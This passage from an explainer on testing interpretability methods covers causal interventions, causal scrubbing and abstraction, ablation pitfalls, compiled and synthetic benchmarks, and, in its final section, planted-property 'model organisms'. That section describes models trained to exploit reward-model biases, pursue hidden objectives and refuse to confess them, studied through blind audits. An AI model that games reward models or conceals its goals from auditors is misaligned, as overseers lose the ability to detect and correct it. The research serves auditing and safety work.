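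To find features for another state to swap in, the researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt about the state containing Oakland and found a group for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

When the "Texas" features were replaced with "California" features, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or if the "Texas" features had been a by-product with no role in the answer, it would still have answered "Austin". General damage to the model would not explain the change either, because damage could produce almost any word and the hypothesis predicted this one. The model named California's capital rather than its largest city, which suggests that it combined the new state with the request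 for a capital already in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

Some of the explanation still rests on the replacement model. The features come from the transcoder, and another transcoder might divide the same activations differently. The graph takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one word to another. It also contains error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those.

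A transcoder feature can write to several layers, so during an intervention the researchers hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run freely from there. Before that layer, the direct effects of one feature on another agree with the graph by construction, so observing them confirms nothing. After it, a mechanism that the graph missed may overwhelm the predicted effect, or a chain of several steps in the graph may turn out not to exist in the original model. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's final answer. Šekrst and Geld likewise treat the Sacramento case as the best available standard because the original model, not its substitute, gave that answer.

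The case was also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does.

### Scrambling everything the hypothesis leaves out

The Dallas interventions changed the parts that the explanation mentions. An explanation also implies that the other parts don't matter, and that each part carries only the information the explanation assigns to it. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues test these implications together in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They turn a hypothesis into a list of activations that one should be able to swap without changing the model's behavior, then make all the swaps and check whether the behavior stays the same.

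Take the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Suppose the hypothesis is that one component reports only whether the repeated name came first or second, that a later component uses this report to pick the other name, and that the rest of the network is irrelevant. The test then goes as follows:

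1. Replace the first component's activation with its activation on a random sentence in which the repeated name also came second, such as one where Anna and Tom go to the park and Tom throws a ball to somebody. If the component only reports position, the swap should do no harm.
2. Give the later component the inputs it needs according to the hypothesis, and replace its other inputs with values from random sentences.
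3. Replace the activations of all the supposedly irrelevant components with values from random sentences.
4. Compare the model's average error (its loss) with its normal loss, and with the loss when its predictions have no connection to the right answers.

If the loss is normally 0.2, rises to 0.7 when the predictions are unrelated to the answers, and is 0.3 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 80% of the performance. The missing 20% means the hypothesis omits something that matters. Perhaps the first component also carries the name "John", which the swap replaced with "Tom".

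How strongly a high score supports a hypothesis depends on how much the hypothesis rules out. The hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the input rules out nothing, so it permits no swaps and scores 100%. Errors can also offset each other. If a hypothesis omits one component that helps the model and another that hurts it, scrambling both may barely change the average loss. *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's series of posts on the method, applies it to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets balance, and uses the results to refine the team's account of how they work.

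### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for a different kind of claim, namely that a network carries out a particular algorithm. It requires the network and the algorithm to respond alike to corresponding interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

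L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Running the network under i and translating the result with τ should give the same outcome as running the algorithm under ω(i).

In a standard example, a model receives two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs match or both are mismatched, as opposed to only one matching. A natural algorithm computes a variable V for whether the first two objects are the same, computes a second variable for the other pair, and checks whether the two variables agree. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues constructed by hand, V corresponds to a pair of neurons. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so the two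 neurons together encode V, but neither does alone.

To test for V in a trained network, researchers use two inputs. For example, the base input could be red, red, blue, green. Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so the right answer is "no". The source input could be red, blue, green, green, for which the answer is also "no". If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes V from the source, both pairs count as mismatched and the answer becomes "yes". So if a part Z of the network's activations carries V, copying Z from the source run into the base run should make the network answer "yes" as well. Copying only the source's answer would fail the test, because that answer is "no".

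Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they repeat it over many pairs. For K pairs of a base input b and a source input s, with M for the network and A for the algorithm,

interchange intervention accuracy = (1/K) · Σ 1[ M(b, Z ← Z(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s)) ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If they agree on 850 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 85%.

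Networks seldom keep a variable in neurons of its own, so a method called distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations in which a few coordinates behave like V. The method can only test an algorithm that somebody has proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong proposals may miss the network's actual causal structure. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between the algorithm and the network does not, on its own, establish where in the network each variable is. To establish that, researchers also have to assign every variable a separate block of the activations.

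### States the model never reaches

Every intervention puts the model in a state it did not reach by itself. If ordinary inputs never produce anything like that state, the output may reflect how the model handles abnormal activations. Zero ablation carries this risk when a component's activation is never near zero, and so does steering with a large coefficient α.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of feature edits made with several tools in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "Check out this haiku I wrote:". For each edit, the researchers checked whether the intended concept appeared in the text and whether the text was still coherent. The edits often worked, but their success varied across features and models, and strong edits tended to make the text worse. Asking for the concept in the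 prompt gave better results. For simple concepts, SAEs and probes did worse than the logit lens, which scores each word in the vocabulary by reading a middle layer's activation as though it were the last layer's. Bhalla and colleagues suspect this was because SAE features were mislabelled and the probes had learned misleading correlations.

When steering a feature fails to produce the expected concept, the label may be wrong, or the intervention may have broken the model before the concept could appear. Success is also ambiguous, because a direction may be able to produce a concept even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent it.

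### Components that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look useless. McGrath and others (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components that are normally idle on the task can take over. Suppose component P contributes 3 points to the model's preference for the right answer, and a backup contributes nothing while P is active but 2.5 points when P is disabled. Ablating P lowers the preference by only half a point, even though P had been contributing 3. Disabling the backup as well would reveal P's full contribution, but researchers have to know that the backup exists.

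This makes a lack of effect weaker evidence that the model does not use the suppressed feature. In the Dallas case, if suppressing "Texas" had left the answer at "Austin", the shortcut could have produced that answer even if the model normally relied on the two-step route.

### Scores that depend on the method of ablation

To evaluate a circuit, researchers keep it intact, ablate everything else and see how well the model still performs. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

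faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is a measure of performance, usually the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the ablated model 0 and the circuit 2.8, faithfulness is 80%.

The formula does not specify what "ablate" means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-evaluated a well-known circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. The circuit's score depended on whether the experimenters ablated whole components outside the circuit or only the connections between them. Replacing activations with values from other sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Computing the averages over more sentences gave higher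 scores.

The most worrying result was that the version of the circuit closest to the original hypothesis, which specified individual connections at particular words, had a median score well over 100%. On the scale above, a circuit that scores 4.2 where the full model scores 3.5 has a faithfulness of 120%. Its output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, presumably because the ablation removed components that normally push the other way. Such a circuit can perform the task well while describing the model poorly.

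There may be no neutral ablation method, because the replacement values help define the circuit's task. Mueller and colleagues note that if researchers replace a name with a randomly chosen one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. Papers should therefore report the ablation method with each faithfulness score, because readers can't compare the scores of circuits from different papers without it.

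### A dormant path

Makelov and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a patch changes behavior exactly as predicted, but does so by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, whose values are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

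With input 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching the third unit from a run with input 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit, also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along that direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0), the hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the runs comes from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, but the patch changes the output by activating the dormant second unit. The third unit is still 1. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction stores the input.

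Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Earlier research had identified attention components in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and others in layers 9 to 11 that act on the signal. The small neural network within layer 8 (its MLP) lies between these two groups and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP's hidden units that, when patched, would make GPT-2 act as if the names had changed places. They did the same for the activation leaving layer 8, which the signal has to pass through. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means that the preference disappears on average, and a larger one means that it reverses.

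| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Activation leaving layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The last row shows the results of their test for this problem. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. A direction that carries the signal should still work without its component in those dimensions. The direction in the activation leaving layer 8 kept nearly all of its effect, while the one in the MLP lost most of it.

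Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along. The same mechanism could explain why editing a fact in a language model can succeed even at weights where the fact does not seem to be stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions show how networks spread information over many units, and they see no reason for a genuine representation to avoid the dimensions that later weights ignore. They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they removed its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject a good direction.

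That calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the whole line on which the direction lies, which means scaling it back to length 1, and the output is then 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 in the same test, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. In a real model, they say, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

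Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 switch to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model's accuracy on the task itself is 91.6%. They often see interchange accuracies of around 85% in their own work, so they count 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes about half of the model's preference, even if patching it alone can't change the answer.

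The evidence from GPT-2 favors Makelov and colleagues on where the signal is. Replacing the MLP's entire activation, which includes the learned direction, moved the model slightly the wrong way, which would be surprising if the model relied on that direction. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel each other, but it would be strange for every such layer to contain such a pair. The dispute matters a great deal to somebody who wants to read the model's state from that direction, but less to somebody who only wants to control the model, because the patch does shift its behavior.

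### Several explanations can pass

Even with sound interventions, more than one explanation may pass. In a tiny XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that computed the function perfectly. These subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. For the two algorithms they searched for, they found 159 places with perfect interchange accuracy.

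The number of explanations increased with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of subnetwork readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, presumably because less of the network was unused.

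These are toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger one, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

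Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations and similar linear maps between activations and variables. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter and colleagues showed that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under a few further assumptions:

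- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- each layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- some activation at each layer would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

This is roughly because, if every input leaves a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activation and compute the values of any algorithm's variables. When an intervention changes one of those variables, the map can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only produces the output from the selected activation.

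Such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps between a simple algorithm for the Mary and John task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training. Control tasks exposed a similar problem in large probes.

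Even the non-linear maps did not fit every algorithm. On the four-object task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first object stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. A search can fail to find an alignment even when one exists.

One response is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and a successful match is informative again. On the four-object task, linear maps worked well in the first layers and worse in the third, while non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all of them, so only the linear maps gave any indication of where the variables were. But this restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case because the maps' accuracy rose as the model learned the task, but they admit that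 they can't turn this intuition into a principle for choosing how complex a map may be.

Another reply is that explanations don't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a model, and they read part of Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search this way. This standard works if the use is clear in advance. It helps less when an auditor has two explanations that agree on every test so far, and one of them includes a hidden goal.

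Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and ask instead which explanations are good. They say that a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map can match to it. But researchers rarely want to explain only the behavior they have already recorded. Geiger and colleagues compare the situation to a child who succeeds at the four-object task with shapes and faces. If the child has the general algorithm, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, and a failure would show that whatever the child had represented was narrower than "sameness".

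Sutter and colleagues' maps fail by this standard. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, interchange accuracy was low. But the same kind of map had done well on held-out sentences that used names seen in training, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed this failure.

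## Networks built so that the answer is known

When several explanations of a network pass every intervention, researchers have no known answer to check them against. To create a known answer, they can write the explanation first, build a network that works that way, and see whether a tool recovers the explanation.

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The programs are in RASP, a language that Weiss and others (2021) designed to match what a transformer can do. An elementwise instruction in RASP computes something at each token position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate instruction chooses a set of positions for each position and averages some value over them, as an attention head does. (A head is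 one of the units that make up an attention layer.)

This program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The next line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The last line averages the marks over the selected positions.

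Tracr builds a graph of which variables depend on which, and lists the values each variable can take. It turns every instruction into a small block of weights using a hand-made library, assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the activation, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network.

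For this program, an activation has 14 numbers. Twelve of them hold the input, which includes the token and its position, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Given the tokens x, a, c, x after a start marker, the network runs as follows:

1. Attention layer 1 does nothing. Tracr's networks always start with an attention layer, and this program has no use for one yet.
2. MLP layer 1 works as a lookup table. It writes 1 into the is_x dimension at both "x" tokens.
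3. The single head in attention layer 2 gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones, and averages is_x over them. At "c" it weights three tokens by 1/3 each. Their marks are 1, 0 and 0, so it writes 1/3 into the frac_prevs dimension. Across the four tokens it writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.
4. MLP layer 2 does nothing, and the network reads its output from frac_prevs.

### Counting right and wrong connections

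The input, the four layers and the output can be treated as six nodes, each of which could send information to any later one, giving 15 possible connections. Four of them form the circuit: the input sends token identity to MLP layer 1 and positions to attention layer 2, and MLP layer 1 feeds attention layer 2, which feeds the output. The other 11 connections do nothing.

Most circuit-finding methods give each connection an importance score, and researchers report those above some cut-off. A reported connection is a true positive if it belongs to the circuit and a false positive if it doesn't. Then

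precision = true positives / connections reported,

recall = true positives / connections in the circuit,

false positive rate = false positives / connections outside the circuit.

Suppose a method ranks the four true connections 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th.

| Connections reported | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
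| Top 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 18% |
| Top 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% | 100% | 27% |

A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under it (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen true connection outranks a randomly chosen false one. There are 4 × 11 = 44 such pairs here, and the true connection ranks higher in 40 of them, so the area is 0.91.

Even this key needs some care. Attention layer 2 uses the positions, but patching that connection from another text of the same length changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts. A method that relies on such patches will miss the connection, which will count as an error when its results are compared with the key.

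### Training a network to follow the program

Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own dimension. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. So a tool that examines one weight or activation at a time could work perfectly on a compiled network and be useless on a trained one.

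Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, with all the other weights frozen. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. But when they compressed a program that sorts numbers, the network remained almost perfectly accurate even though its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compressed network had apparently replaced a row of on-off indicators for each token's target position with a single number. Because it now did the task differently, the program no longer described it exactly.

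Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a new network from scratch and use interventions to hold it to the program. They assign each of the program's variables to a part of the network, such as an attention head, and penalise three kinds of error:

- the network gives the wrong answer;
- an interchange intervention on an assigned part has a different effect from the matching intervention on the program;
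- an intervention on an unassigned part changes the output.

The last penalty is their addition to an older method, interchange intervention training. For a base input b with correct answer y, a source input s and an unassigned part Z, it is

strictness loss = Σ Loss( y, M(b, Z ← Z(s)) ),

where M is the network and the sum runs over pairs of inputs.

A small example shows why the older method is not enough. Suppose a program computes 3x + 2, and the assigned part of a network computes exactly that while two unassigned parts add x and −x to the output. The extra terms cancel, so the network is always right and passes every interchange test on the assigned part. But on input b = 1, patching only the part that adds x with its value from input s = 5 changes the output from 5 to 9. The strictness loss penalises this effect because the part that causes it is outside the supposed circuit.

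InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the Mary and John task. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based networks, each trained until it passed every intervention test on held-out inputs. Parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output in networks trained without the strictness loss, but had little effect in networks trained with it. The strictly trained networks also had weights distributed much like those of an ordinary network. As another check on realism, the researchers ran one circuit-finding method on compiled, strictly trained and ordinary networks, disabled the parts it left out of the circuit, and compared the networks' remaining accuracy. The strictly trained networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than the compiled networks did.

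Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may not be entirely correct, because setting parts outside them to zero changed the outputs. The outputs probably changed because strict training only swaps in values that a part takes on other inputs. A part that always contributes the same constant therefore passes this test even if the network depends on the constant.

### How circuit-finding methods scored

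Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components on or off, and a variant masks connections instead. Edge attribution patching saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Its integrated-gradients version averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs, so the estimate depends less on the slope at any one point.

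ACDC did best overall, although its lead over attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. Subnetwork probing on connections was a close third, and plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), with a randomly chosen ACDC score being higher than a randomly chosen score from that method about 74% of the time.

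Conmy and others (2023), cited by Gupta and colleagues, had compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on a few tasks, mostly against circuits that people had worked out by hand. They found no significant difference. A larger set of networks whose circuits are known exactly could therefore settle the comparison, at least for small networks that each do one thing.

### A benchmark on ordinary language models

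Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests methods on real language models, mostly without relying on known circuits. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include the Mary and John sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB uses a model for a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

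In the circuit track, a method produces nine circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model's connections. The benchmark replaces the activations outside each circuit with those from a different prompt, then computes faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best.

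CPR and CMD can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 100%. On the Mary and John task with Gemma-2, attribution patching with integrated gradients reached a CPR of 3.20. The circuits behind that score favour the right name far more strongly than the full model does, so CMD is the better score for understanding how the model works.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching and methods that train masks did best in this track. Attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.01 on Llama-3.1 for the Mary and John task, compared with 0.74 for randomly chosen connections. On the harder science questions, its CMD was 0.22.

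The causal-variable track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. Each method identifies features of an activation. The benchmark then replaces their values with those from another prompt and measures how often the output changes as expected if those features encode the variable. The next table gives this success rate for three variables, averaged over layers, from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

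| What gets patched | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | Answer to a multiple-choice question (Gemma-2) | Carried digit in addition (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by distributed alignment search | 75% | 95% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 84% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 73% | 38% |
| The whole activation | 48% | 61% | 35% |

Here "neurons" means the plain dimensions of the activation. For both neurons and SAE features, a mask trained on labelled examples selected which ones to patch, so the comparison is between the units themselves. SAE features were no better than neurons, and were clearly worse on two of these variables. This is disappointing because SAEs are meant to supply better units than neurons. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it can learn any direction from the labelled examples, while the masks can only select from a fixed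 set.

A low score in this track is hard to interpret. On Gemma-2's additions, all four approaches scored between 29% and 33% for the carried digit. They may all have missed the variable, or Gemma-2 may add without storing the carry separately. In a network compiled from a known program, researchers would already know whether the carry was stored separately.

Arad and colleagues also report outside teams' results on the benchmark since its release, and no method was best on every task and score. Mondorf and others averaged the importance scores of several methods and raised the best CPR for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task from 2.30 to 2.43. Nikankin and others lowered the best CMD on the same task from 0.03 to 0.02 by discarding connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful depending on which examples they sampled. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, however,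 their method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

The gains were larger for causal variables. Hirlimann and others added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised its success rate on Llama-3.1 from 75% to about 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did in networks with random weights. A version with a single simple non-linearity did about as well as one with an extra trained layer, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from flexibility alone. Running both versions on a random network would test this more directly.

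### Synthetic features for SAEs

InterpBench is of little use for testing SAEs because each of its networks has too few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, skip the network and generate activations directly from features they have chosen. Each artificial activation is

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b,

where the d's are known directions, the c's say how active each feature is, and b is a fixed offset. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 are active at a time. To make the data more realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the features very different frequencies and made some tend to occur together. They also arranged 10,880 of them in trees. A "golden retriever" feature, say, can only be active if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together.

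Because the true directions are known, researchers can pair them with the SAE's directions and average the cosine similarities, as Song and colleagues did for two SAEs. Researchers can also treat each SAE feature as a detector for its true counterpart. If the true feature is active on 100 samples, the SAE feature on 80, and both on 60, the detector's precision is 60/80 = 75% and its recall is 60/100 = 60%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

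No SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Their training makes the first few features reconstruct the activation on their own before the others add detail. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well but matched the true features poorly. They select features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next. Because the true directions overlap slightly, the remainder partly lines up with some unrelated direction, and adding that direction reduces the error without identifying a real feature.

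Researchers had already seen both patterns in SAEs trained on language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of concepts despite poor reconstruction, while matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests. Finding the same patterns with synthetic data is good evidence that the data resembles real activations in ways that matter for ranking SAEs.

But the result can depend on the details of the data. In the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, most kinds of SAE recovered few of the features, but a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. The simulated activations are also much more crowded than those in SynthSAEBench. They have about 20 active features at a time in 100 dimensions, a ratio of one fifth, compared with less than one twentieth in SynthSAEBench. Failure in this simulation is therefore weaker evidence against an SAE.

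Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the measures they apply to real SAEs, as Song and colleagues did for agreement between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and checks whether standard scores, such as sparse probing, rise and fall with how well the SAEs recover the true features. This method can't test scores for English labels, because the artificial activations don't come from text.

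### What failure and success are worth

The people who build these testbeds mostly argue that a method should succeed on them before anyone trusts it on other models. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a minimum bar, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a language model. Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that methods that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

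That conclusion follows only if the testbed is easier than a real model in every respect the tool depends on, and InterpBench may not be. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every test. This could explain why plain attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did so badly. The same method had a CMD of only 0.03 on GPT-2 for the Mary and John task, as good as the integrated-gradients version. A failure on a testbed is strong evidence against a tool once researchers have ruled out a peculiarity of the testbed as the cause. A failure on SynthSAEBench is stronger evidence than one on InterpBench, because SynthSAEBench's activations are sums of a few fixed directions, as SAEs assume.

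Success on these networks transfers less reliably to ordinary models. MIB scores methods both against the known circuit in InterpBench and on ordinary models, which allows a direct comparison. One version of plain attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing activations with averages, and another estimates the effect of replacing them with activations from a different prompt. Against the known circuit, where higher is better, the version with averages scored 0.78, the other version scored 0.73, and a random choice scored 0.44. On GPT-2, where lower is better, the version with averages did worse, scoring 0.29 compared with 0.03 for the other version.

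InterpBench may be a poor guide to GPT-2. The scoring rule may also be responsible, because MIB scores circuits by swapping in activations from a different prompt, which favours the version designed for such swaps. Scoring the GPT-2 circuits again using average activations instead would help to separate these explanations. If the ranking reversed, the scoring rule would be the more likely cause.

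## Language models with planted secrets and goals

Researchers know exactly what a tool should find in compiled networks and synthetic activations, but neither contains anything like a secret or a goal. To test whether a tool can find one, researchers train an ordinary language model to have a secret or goal of their choosing. The result is a planted-property model, often called a model organism.

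### How researchers plant a property and score an audit

Researchers plant a property in a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new texts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trains some models on demonstrations and others on synthetic documents. The demonstrations are 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the planted behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The 40,000 synthetic documents describe evaluations in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 showed the behavior. During an audit, a prompt tells the model that it is PRISM-4 but does not mention the behavior.

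A model that has learned a behavior this way often admits it when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and demonstration-trained models on about 9%. Because an auditor could uncover the behavior by asking, the researchers added a second phase of training. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions, another language model rewrote them to reveal nothing, and the researchers trained the target model on the rewritten answers.

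To score an audit, researchers give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they planted. The auditor submits an explanation, and a grader compares it with the correct answer. The auditor can be a person or an AI agent, a language model that investigates on its own with a set of tools. An agent can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer, so researchers can measure a tool by how much more often agents succeed with it than without it.

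### An audit by four human teams

The best-known audit appears in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and others. AI companies train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second AI trained to imitate human ratings. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases, including high scores for recipes that contain chocolate and low scores for answers that tell users to see a doctor.

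Claude 3.5 Haiku was first trained on synthetic documents about a made-up University of Oxford study that catalogued all 52 biases, and then trained to act on 47 of them. The model readily explained that it was aiming for high scores, so it was also trained never to admit this. Part of that training taught it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The five remaining biases tested what the model had learned. The model also exploited biases it had not practised. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models favour them. Anthropic concludes that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

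Four teams then audited the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. After a period of free exploration, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the few training documents that described the biases. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

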